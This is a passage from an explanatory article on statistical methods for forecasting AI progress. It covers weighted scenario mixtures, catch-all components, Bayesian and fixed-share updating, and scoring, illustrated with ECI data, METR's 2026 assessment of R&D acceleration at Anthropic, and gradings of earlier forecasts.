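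The error is larger when a forecaster multiplies evidence instead of averaging it. Suppose the ECI and METR's time horizon each show an acceleration, and each result is three times as likely if a trend break has happened as if it hasn't. Starting from a 20% chance of a break, one such result raises the chance to 43%. Two would raise it to 69% if they were independent, but these two measure largely the same models, so the right answer is much closer to 43%. Likewise, if a forecaster has already counted the 2024 break as a precedent for faster progress, an upward bend in a curve fitted to the same years isn't a reason to raise the weight of faster progress again.

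### A component for being wrong

All these rules assume that the listed components cover what can happen and that someone has calculated them correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show what to do about the chance that this is false. Let X be an event and A the statement that the argument behind a forecast is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true, and ¬A means that A is false. A calculation supplies only P(X|A), because no argument can fully allow for its own failure.

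In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The reader's total is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

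Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: the theory is adequate, the model built on it is adequate, and the calculation is correct. A forecaster who is 99% sure of the theory, 97% sure of the model given the theory, and 99% sure of the calculation is only about 95% sure of all three. No part deserves complete trust, including the calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. In AI forecasting, a programming error inflated the speed-up in the AI 2027 model.

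In a weighted forecast, the second term becomes a catch-all component, a wide distribution that stands for "none of the above". Without it, the worked example gives a score above 190 a chance of about one in a million, which is too small to believe when the calculation rests on four round numbers. The forecaster could give 5% weight to a catch-all in which the gain over the starting score has an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 points. Under this component, the score never falls below its starting value and has a long upper tail. The other weights would each shrink by a twentieth so that the total stays at 100%.

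| | Four scenarios | With a 5% catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a score above 172 | 15% | 16% |
| Chance of a score above 190 | 0.0001% | 0.5% |
| Log score if the result is 166 | −2.60 | −2.63 |
| Log score if the result is 190 | −13.4 | −8.0 |

The correction hardly changes a moderate probability but multiplies the tiny one by several thousand. Ord and colleagues make the same point about risk estimates and add that the chance of error also lowers probabilities close to 100%.

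The catch-all is still necessary when the scenarios cover every possible rate of progress, as the four intervals do. The component for a scenario might be too narrow, the weights might be badly wrong, or Epoch might change how it calculates the index. The catch-all's 5% weight and the shape of its distribution are guesses, but leaving it out amounts to guessing that its weight is zero.

### Adjusting the model's answer

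Forecasters who build models often also publish an all-things-considered forecast, which allows for what the model leaves out. In April 2025 the two versions of the AI 2027 timelines model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's all-things-considered median was 2030. He gave some weight to the possibility that the model rested on confused thinking, used a poor framework or omitted important factors. He also gave some weight to other approaches, which mostly pointed to later dates.

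Ord and colleagues' formula gives an idea of how large such an adjustment is. Suppose, for illustration, that the models gave an 80% chance of a superhuman coder by Lifland's median date, and that everything outside them gave 10%. To bring the combined chance down to 50%, the outside view needs a weight of

w = (80 − 50) / (80 − 10) = 43%

With these figures, moving the median by two or three years means giving the model a weight of only a little more than one half. An adjustment that seems small in years can imply serious doubt about the model, so it helps to state the weight as well as the date.

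In January 2026, Lifland adjusted the new AI Futures Model's forecasts in both directions. He expected the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model did. He expected AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work about a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy, both of which would speed up progress.

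When forecasters know what the model is missing and which way it would move the result, they should shift the forecast, and preferably add the missing factor to the model. When they suspect an error but don't know its direction, they should widen the forecast. Both adjustments rely on judgement, so they can bring back the opinions the model was supposed to test. Publishing the model's output beside the adjusted figure lets readers see how much the adjustments changed the forecast.

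Alexander includes a catch-all in his forecast without using a model. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He allows for dates after 2045 partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

### Mode, median and mean

Alexander's forecast is skewed. The second quarter of his probability covers seven years, the third covers eleven, and the last has no end date. In a skewed forecast, the mode (the most likely value), the median (the value with a 50% chance on either side) and the mean can be years apart.

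They almost coincide in the worked example, at 165.2, 164.8 and 165.4, but they differ much more when the forecast is of the date the frontier ECI will reach 175 instead of its level on a given day. Ignoring the scatter, the wait from December 2025 is 8 months at the doubled rate, 16 months at the present rate, two and a half years at the slower rate and ten years in a stall. The mode and the median are both 16 months, while the mean is 2.4 years. If progress in the stall were 1 point a year instead of 2, the mean would rise to 3.4 years and the median wouldn't change. If there were any chance of never reaching 175, the mean would be infinite. Forecasts of dates should therefore use medians and other quantiles.

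When a forecast has two well-separated peaks, even the median can mislead. Suppose the present rate has a 55% chance and the doubled rate 45%. The mode is 166, the median is 170 and the mean is 171. The median and mean both fall between the peaks, where the density is lower. At 171, it is little more than a third of the density at 166.

Readers can mistake a mode for a median, as the public reaction to *AI 2027* showed. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to it in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI and that their medians had been somewhat later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

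The mode of a forecast for AGI's arrival date is usually earlier than the median, because AGI could arrive decades late but could not arrive before the day of the forecast. For example, a lognormal distribution with its peak in mid-2027 and its median in mid-2028 has its mean in early 2029. The most likely year is 2027, but its probability is only about 23%, so someone who held this forecast could write a story set in 2027 and still think AGI would probably arrive in some other year.

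Several newspapers nevertheless reported the story as a confident prediction. When the AI Futures Project released its new model, some compared the old mode, 2027, with the new medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years, but it looks like three and a half when measured from 2027. The newspapers made the mistake, but the project had put its mode in the title and displayed its medians much less prominently, as Lifland has acknowledged.

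### What to publish

To let readers use a weighted forecast and check it later, a forecaster should publish at least the following:

- The weights, with the source of each, and a range where the sources disagree. This includes the weight of the catch-all.
- The components, as full distributions. Readers can then put in their own weights. Someone who gives the doubled rate 30% in the worked example, and scales the others down, gets a 29% chance of a score above 172 without rebuilding anything.
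- The conditions. For the ECI, these include the date, what counts as a released model, which edition of the index will settle the question, and whether the forecast assumes that no government orders a pause.
- The quantiles of the combined forecast, with the probability of any threshold that matters for a decision. For the four-scenario mixture, the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles are 155.7, 161.1, 164.8, 168.6 and 178.3.

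## Revising the weights as evidence arrives

The worked example's forecast was for 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI gave the new model 167 ECI points, which set the frontier. The mixture's median was 164.8, so the score was not very surprising, but it is strong evidence about which scenario had held since December.

Bayes' rule, which also underlies Bayesian model averaging, converts the evidence into new weights. If pᵢ(y) is the density that scenario i's component gave to the observed score y, the weight wᵢ becomes

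wᵢ′ = wᵢ pᵢ(y) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(y)

| Scenario | Weight in December 2025 | Density at 167 | Weight after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 10% | 0.0003 | 0.04% |
| Return to the rate before April 2024 | 25% | 0.017 | 6% |
| Present rate | 50% | 0.126 | 94% |
| Doubled rate | 15% | 0.0005 | 0.1% |

The score's probability density was about seven and a half times as high under the present rate as under the slower rate, so the odds in favor of the present rate rose from 2 to 1 to 15 to 1.

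The very small weights are unreliable because they come from the far tails of the components. If the doubled-rate component's standard deviation were 6 instead of 3, its weight after the result would be about thirty times as large, at 3.6%. The catch-all component is less sensitive. If its weight had started at 5%, it would now be 2.3%, and the forecaster should reset it to 5% for the next forecast, since the chance of having overlooked something hasn't halved.

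### Allowing for a later change

The 0.1% is the probability that the doubled rate had held since December. For the next forecast, the forecaster needs the probability that it will hold from now on, and it could still begin tomorrow even if it didn't hold last spring. Bayes' rule in this form assumes that one scenario holds throughout, so every further score near the present-rate line multiplies the doubled rate's weight by another small factor, until the weight is close to zero. Yet based on precedent alone, the chance of a trend break in a period of this length was 18%.

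The usual remedy is to move a little weight between the scenarios after each update. With n scenarios and a switching rate α,

wᵢ″ = (1 − α) wᵢ′ + α/n

Every scenario loses a fraction α of its weight, and the total removed is divided equally among all four. With a switching rate of α = 10%, the weights become about 2.5% for the stall, 8% for the slower rate, 87% for the present rate and 2.6% for the doubled rate. Each scenario gets back a quarter of the weight it loses, so the assumed chance of switching to a different scenario is 7.5%.

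Suppose the rate then doubles at once, and nine months later the frontier score lies exactly on the doubled-rate line, at about 189. A forecaster who skipped the switching step would now give the doubled rate a weight of about 50%, while one who included it would give 96%.

The step keeps every scenario's weight at 2.5% or more at the start of each forecast, so the mixture's log score on that forecast can't be more than 3.7 below the best component's. Even if nothing ever changes, the step lowers the log score by at most 0.08 per forecast.

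The 10% switching rate is a judgement, though, and on the low side. To match the 18% from precedent, it would have to be 24%, which would leave the present rate with a weight of 77%. Equal sharing also treats a stall as being as likely as a doubling. A forecaster who disagrees can divide the redistributed weight in proportion to the original weights, which gives the stall 1.0% and the doubled rate 1.6%.

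Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced this kind of rule as "fixed share" in *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998). Their guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, but the forecaster has to supply the switching rate.

James Hamilton's Markov-switching model, from a 1989 paper on the American business cycle, uses data to estimate the rates of switching between expansion and recession, and lets the two rates differ. He estimated that an expansion had about a 90% chance of continuing into the next quarter and a recession about 75%. Post-war America had enough recessions to estimate these rates, but AI progress has had only one well-documented break at the frontier, so a forecaster using Hamilton's model would still have to take the rates from precedent or judgement.

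Unlike the two methods above, Ryan Adams and David MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) doesn't need a list of scenarios. It assigns a probability to each possible date of the last change and makes a forecast for each date from the data since then. It can therefore represent a new rate of 23 points a year as easily as one of 30. It also replaces a single chosen window, such as "models since 2024", with a weighted average over windows. With AI data it is slow to adapt, because it has to estimate a new rate from scratch and a frontier model arrives only every month or two.

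### False alarms and delay

A higher switching rate helps the forecaster notice a real change sooner but makes false alarms more likely. The table starts from the weights after the September result and applies one switching step. The delay is the time until a score on the doubled-rate line would make the doubled rate more probable than the present rate. The last two columns cover the case where the present rate continues. They show how far above the present-rate line a single score six months later would have to be to cause a false alarm, and the chance that ordinary scatter would produce a score at least that high.

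| Switching rate | Delay | Points above the line | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 months | 11.8 | 0.004% |
| 1% | 8.0 months | 10.4 | 0.03% |
| 10% | 6.4 months | 8.0 | 0.4% |
| 30% | 5.1 months | 6.5 | 1.6% |

Every setting takes at least about five months to detect a doubling. The example understates the risk of false alarms because it assumes that the forecaster knows the old rate, the new rate and the date of the change. When Ho and colleagues had to estimate all three from simulated scores, their method raised a false alarm 38% of the time. Checking again after every release also creates more chances for a false alarm.

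The delay is proportional to the scatter. If the standard deviation of the scores rose from 3 to 6, the delay would grow from 6.4 months to almost 13. Measurement is moving toward more scatter, according to METR's update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

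Forecasters can guard against both errors by writing down in advance which evidence would change the forecast and by how much, so that readers can hold them to it. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defined a true fourfold gain as being as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. The post called such a gain very unlikely, but said that good evidence for it would radically shorten the forecast.

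### A jump or a new rate

Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind that claim, had already prompted a dispute about the trend. Anthropic measures its models on the AECI, its own version of the ECI, and Mythos Preview scored well above the line through earlier Claude models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the size of the jump in its title.

A single high score could reflect either a one-time jump, after which progress continues at the old rate from a higher level, or a change in the rate itself. Forecasting AI Futures gives a reason to suspect a jump. Leaked information placed Mythos Preview in a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models, so it may have used more training compute than the trend would suggest. Progress could slow once compute returned to trend, though perhaps to a pace still faster than before. The jump may also be smaller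 than it looks if Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks than for the ones Epoch AI runs.

Only scores from later models can distinguish the two explanations. In the example, both lines start at the high score and diverge by 15 points a year. Scatter affects both the starting score and the later one, so their difference has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. A later score on the steeper line therefore favours a new rate by 10 to 1 only after about seven months. If the high score came from a spring 2026 model, that would be late autumn.

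The public models of the following months didn't settle whether progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The blogger thezvi had always doubted this account but grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it was a valid reading of the public data. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The evidence against it came from models that Anthropic hadn't released.

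### METR's look inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to thezvi's summary of the report, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR worked from these records alone and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

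METR found that the AECI grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models had gained about as much in one year as in the previous two. To put released and unreleased models on one timeline, METR dated each model by when most employees could use it.

The unreleased models matter a good deal to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration in the document it published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because of the newer data. The unreleased models also make a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump, since after a jump they would have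 fallen on a line parallel to the old one.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models for the fit. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Most fit about equally well, and the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. This makes a large difference to the weights. In the worked example, the doubled-rate scenario begins at 22.5 points a year, 1.5 times the present rate. The confidence interval alone would leave almost no doubt that Anthropic had crossed the equivalent line, but the wider range includes values that amount to hardly any acceleration.

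METR's overall judgement draws on more than the AECI. Most but not all of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The AECI measures work that is easy to check, and progress on vaguer problems may be slower. The speed-up could also look larger than it is if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. However, some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended.

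METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Employees gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, putting their personal speed-up from the best internal model at about 12-fold, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast.

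Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where this had affected its conclusions, and it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He adds that many of METR's conclusions match his own, though he finds it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

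That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but it leaves a forecaster with two claims of very different quality. The 1.9 figure comes with a method, an interval and alternative analyses, while the 80% figure is an expert guess with undisclosed grounds. The most alarming forecasts of November depend on the 80%.

### The same break, a year late?

One objection comes from a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. The frontier ECI began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But if one draws a separate line for each company, only OpenAI's models sped up then. Anthropic's had their one speedup in late 2025, also about twofold, and it is visible in the ordinary ECI. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's shouldn't also be due to large-scale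 reasoning training, a year later.

METR's finding about compute doesn't fully rule this out, because a company can move compute from other training into reasoning training without making the total grow faster. METR allows for other causes in late 2025, so the disagreement is about what has kept the rate high since then. METR's evidence on that point is redacted.

After OpenAI's break, its line was straight again at the higher slope. If Anthropic's speed-up has the same cause, its line should stay straight too. If the speed-up comes mostly from AI helping with the research, better models should speed up the research further, and the line should keep bending upwards. As with exponential and superexponential curves, the choice of explanation hardly affects a forecast for the next few months but largely determines one for 2028.

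The comment also shows how the frontier can mislead. The frontier is the highest of several companies' lines, so it can bend upwards when a faster company overtakes a slower one, even if neither has changed its pace. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate moves towards tenfold as Anthropic's share of the total rises, without either company speeding up.

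### From one laboratory to the frontier

METR's result and the updated weights can both be right, because METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace by October 2026, while the weights apply to the frontier across all developers. The September frontier score left the doubled rate with a weight of 2.6%, even after the switching step. The frontier ECI rose at about 16 points a year between December 2025 and September 2026, and OpenAI held the record at the end of that period.

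When a company behind the leader speeds up, the frontier doesn't change until that company catches up. If it is 5 points behind and gains 30 points a year while the leader gains 15, it catches up in four months, and the frontier then rises 30 points a year. A forecaster who watches only the frontier would see no change for those four months and would then need several more to tell the new slope from scatter.

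Public data also lag behind internal progress. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary critical of Anthropic, reports chief executive Dario Amodei's account that the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026. A constant delay moves the public trend line to the right without changing its slope, but a growing delay flattens it. If the gap between internal use and release widens from two months to five over a year, an internal rate of 30 points a year appears in public data as 22.5, the boundary between the present-rate and doubled-rate scenarios.

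Company statements can lag as well. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two, Brinsa writes, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

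So a forecaster should use METR's assessment to change the weights for the frontier, but without assuming that the frontier's rate has doubled too. Suppose the forecaster gives a 60% chance that Anthropic's faster pace will last through the next forecast period, and a 50% chance that, if it does, Anthropic will lead the public frontier for most of that time. The doubled rate would then get a weight of 30% or a little more, over ten times what the frontier scores alone supported. Both probabilities are open to argument, but they address the questions that should determine the weight.

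The forecaster shouldn't treat the successive reports as separate confirmations. According to thezvi, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. That estimate, the later estimate of 1.7 and METR's 1.9 cover mostly the same models, with a few new ones added each time.

### What a doubling requires

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress is more significant than it sounds. She infers from the doubling how much help researchers must be getting. Cotra, whose biological anchors appeared earlier, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

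Capability depends on compute as well as algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, the algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Let c be the part of the old growth that came from compute and a the part that came from algorithms. The required speed-up k of the algorithms follows from

c + k a = 2 (c + a), so k = 2 + c/a

Cotra puts k at about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up. In Ho and colleagues' figures, compute contributed 0.23 units a year and algorithms 0.32, which gives 2.7.

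If labour and experiments matter equally for better algorithms, progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling the pace takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that after several months at that pace, AI must be making researchers about ten times as fast.

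She notes that this agrees well with the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation could have given many other answers. With the exponent of 0.67 that Whitfill and colleagues use for labour, speeding up the algorithms 2.7-fold takes only about 4.5 times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If the 80% is too high and much of the gain came from reasoning training, even less help is needed.

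Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple series can produce such a date. Anthropic has just made progress in one year that would have taken two at the old rate. If each further step of that size takes half as long as the one before, the next steps take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and their total never exceeds one year.

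The result depends on the assumption that each step takes half as long as the one before. If each step is r times as fast as the last, the total is 1/(r − 1) years, which is one year for r = 2, 3.3 years for r = 1.3, and ten years for r = 1.1. If r is 1 or less, the total grows without limit and there is no explosion. The data contain only one doubling, which may have had a cause that won't recur, so they can't show what r will be. The extrapolation is a good reason to give fast scenarios more weight, but it is too weak a basis for a central forecast.

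### A model that gave its own future 4%

The AI Futures Project had published new forecasts from its model less than three months before METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), dated 10 November, compares those forecasts with METR's result. METR's figures imply that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 is 1.72). Even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 at less than 4%. According to the team, progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story.

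Others were surprised too. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, thezvi reports. thezvi was less surprised and tells those who made large revisions that they must have misjudged something earlier. That is a little harsh, because events given a 4% chance sometimes happen even when the forecast is sound. But Anthropic had been publishing hints for months, and a forecaster who revised only in November had probably given them too little weight.

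In response, the team kept the model's existing parameter distributions, discarded every simulated path that didn't match METR's estimate, and took its forecast from the remaining paths. This applies Bayes' rule to whole paths, with a likelihood of one for those that match and zero for the rest. The main milestone is now the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

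Lifland and colleagues set the filtered model beside several extrapolations that leave out most of its machinery:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model, keeping only paths with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
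| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff's reports of their own speed-up, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line forecast of research taste gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The filtered model gives an earlier date than all the extrapolations because its surviving paths mostly start with better research taste and it lets automation speed up further progress. The dates moved later when the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because most of the paths that reach 1.7 in November were climbing faster than that.

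The filtered date is the least trustworthy because fewer than 40 of a thousand simulated paths would survive the filter, and those paths use parameter values that the forecasters had thought improbable. The filter also treats 1.7 as certain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3, and if AI accounted for 80% of that gain, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.24. A less drastic method would keep all the paths and weight each one by how probable METR's findings would be if that path were true.

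Filtering on the estimate assumes the evidence has unlimited strength, so the result can differ greatly from an update that weighs the evidence. Suppose a forecaster trusts the model's 4% probability that the speed-up from AI is 1.7 or more, and thinks METR's findings are five times as likely if it is than if it is not. The probability then rises to only 17%. Reaching even odds would take findings that are 24 times as likely.

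But few people should trust the 4% that far, because the same result is evidence against the model. If a forecaster gave the model a weight of 90% and a catch-all 10%, and the catch-all allowed a 20% chance of such a speed-up, then a real speed-up would raise the catch-all's weight to 36%. The team looked for errors in the model's parameters and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. Until it does, the filtered paths match one observation but may match it for the wrong reason.

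The simple extrapolations are useful here because they don't depend on the model's structure. But they share much of their data, which come from Anthropic, and some rely on the staff reports that METR considers very weak. Their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent methods would be.

In their all-things-considered forecasts, which assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, all the team's forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. METR's report was the largest single influence.

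### Anthropic's own verdict, and a delay

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra summarises the rule, the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She read METR's report as showing that this had already happened.

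On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the amended prospectus, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, because the earlier document concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

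A forecaster can learn something from the announcement, because Anthropic has seen everything it redacted from METR's report. But the announcement is a forecast based on much of the same data METR used, so it isn't a second measurement. McCandlish had promised a fuller analysis of the company's pace within weeks of METR's report.

Evidence soon emerged against the assumption of no deliberate slowdown. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin the main training of its next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November, to improve security and alignment. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, so nobody can verify the delay.

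Even at a doubled rate of 30 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress adds about 3.5 points, little more than the ordinary scatter. The delay therefore justifies moving dates back by weeks. It matters more for the probability of a longer pause.

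## How these forecasts did when AI progress changed pace

By September 2026 the outcome of the worked example was known. The frontier ECI was 167, so a forecaster could compare the mixture's score with the score of each of its components. One component, in which progress continues at the present rate, is also the plain trend forecast.

| Forecast | Log score at 167 |
|---|---|
| Stall | −8.1 |
| Return to the rate before April 2024 | −4.1 |
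| Present rate (the plain trend) | −2.1 |
| Doubled rate | −7.6 |
| Mixture | −2.7 |

The mixture scored 0.63 lower than the plain trend. A mixture has to lose to the component that turns out right, because it also gave probability to things that didn't happen. It did better than the weighted average of the four components' scores, which is −4.0, but that is no achievement, since the logarithm guarantees it:

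ln(Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ wᵢ ln pᵢ

It is fair to compare a weighted forecast with the one the forecaster would otherwise have published, which is usually the plain trend. The scenario that turned out to be most accurate is too hard to beat, and the average scenario is too easy.

The mixture scored 0.63 lower than the trend, but it would have scored 4.8 higher if the rate had doubled and the ECI had reached 177. It therefore does better than the trend on average if such doublings happen in more than about 12% of nine-month periods. The weights from precedent gave the doubled rate only about 7%, so by that standard the example's invented weights hedged too much against a doubling. The precedent weights, with about 90% on the present rate, score only about 0.1 lower than the trend when the rate holds and would still have scored 4 higher after a doubling. They match the trend's average score if the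 rate doubles in about one period out of forty.

To check calibration, the forecaster records the percentile at which each outcome fell. The score of 167 fell at the mixture's 66th percentile. Over a long series, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. If they cluster near the top, the forecasts were too low, and if they cluster at both ends, the forecasts were too narrow. A short series is weak evidence of calibration, because even with ten forecasts and perfectly calibrated 90% intervals, there is a 26% chance that at least two outcomes fall outside their intervals.

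### Forecasts for 2025

The first good test of AI forecasts after the break of 2024 is a survey by AI Digest, whose results Epoch AI reviewed in early 2026. Most of its 421 participants heard of it through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. They were not a neutral sample, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Participants forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, many of them just after OpenAI had announced o3. The starting scores in the table include o3's results where it had any.

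| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the experts' level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
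| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Percentage points are a poor measure of these misses, because gaining a point near the top of a benchmark takes more capability than gaining one in the middle. In the formula behind the ECI, capability rises in proportion to the log odds of the score. On that scale, SWE-bench Verified gained about half as much as the median forecast implied, Cybench nearly twice as much, OSWorld 1.4 times as much, and FrontierMath almost exactly as much. The forecasters had the overall pace about right, and their errors on single benchmarks were in both directions, as expected from ordinary scatter within a component.

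Some of the errors came from assumptions about how companies would behave. Many of the participants who explained their Cybench forecasts expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores, because a model that wins hacking contests would attract scrutiny. Others expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to approach the ceiling because companies work so hard on it. Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 87% of the benchmark's problems, but no single model had solved that many.

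Revenue reached almost twice the median forecast. About half of this error came from an outdated starting figure, which better scenario weights would not have corrected. The starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by December, OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have taken revenue from $6.4 billion to $22 billion. The rest of the error arose because revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

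The survey also included yes-or-no questions on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average log score was −0.72, slightly worse than the −0.69 from answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge by.

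The short-term forecasts of people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those of people who expected them later, so short-term accuracy gave no grounds for preferring either group's long-term view. One participant scored her own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found them somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She points out that this is the reverse of what people usually assume about AI forecasts.

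### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a single detailed story, so it resembles one component of a weighted mixture of scenarios. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated the pace of real events relative to the story. A pace of 1 means events arrive on the story's schedule, and 0.5 means they take twice as long. Across the quantitative predictions for 2025, the pace was about 0.65.

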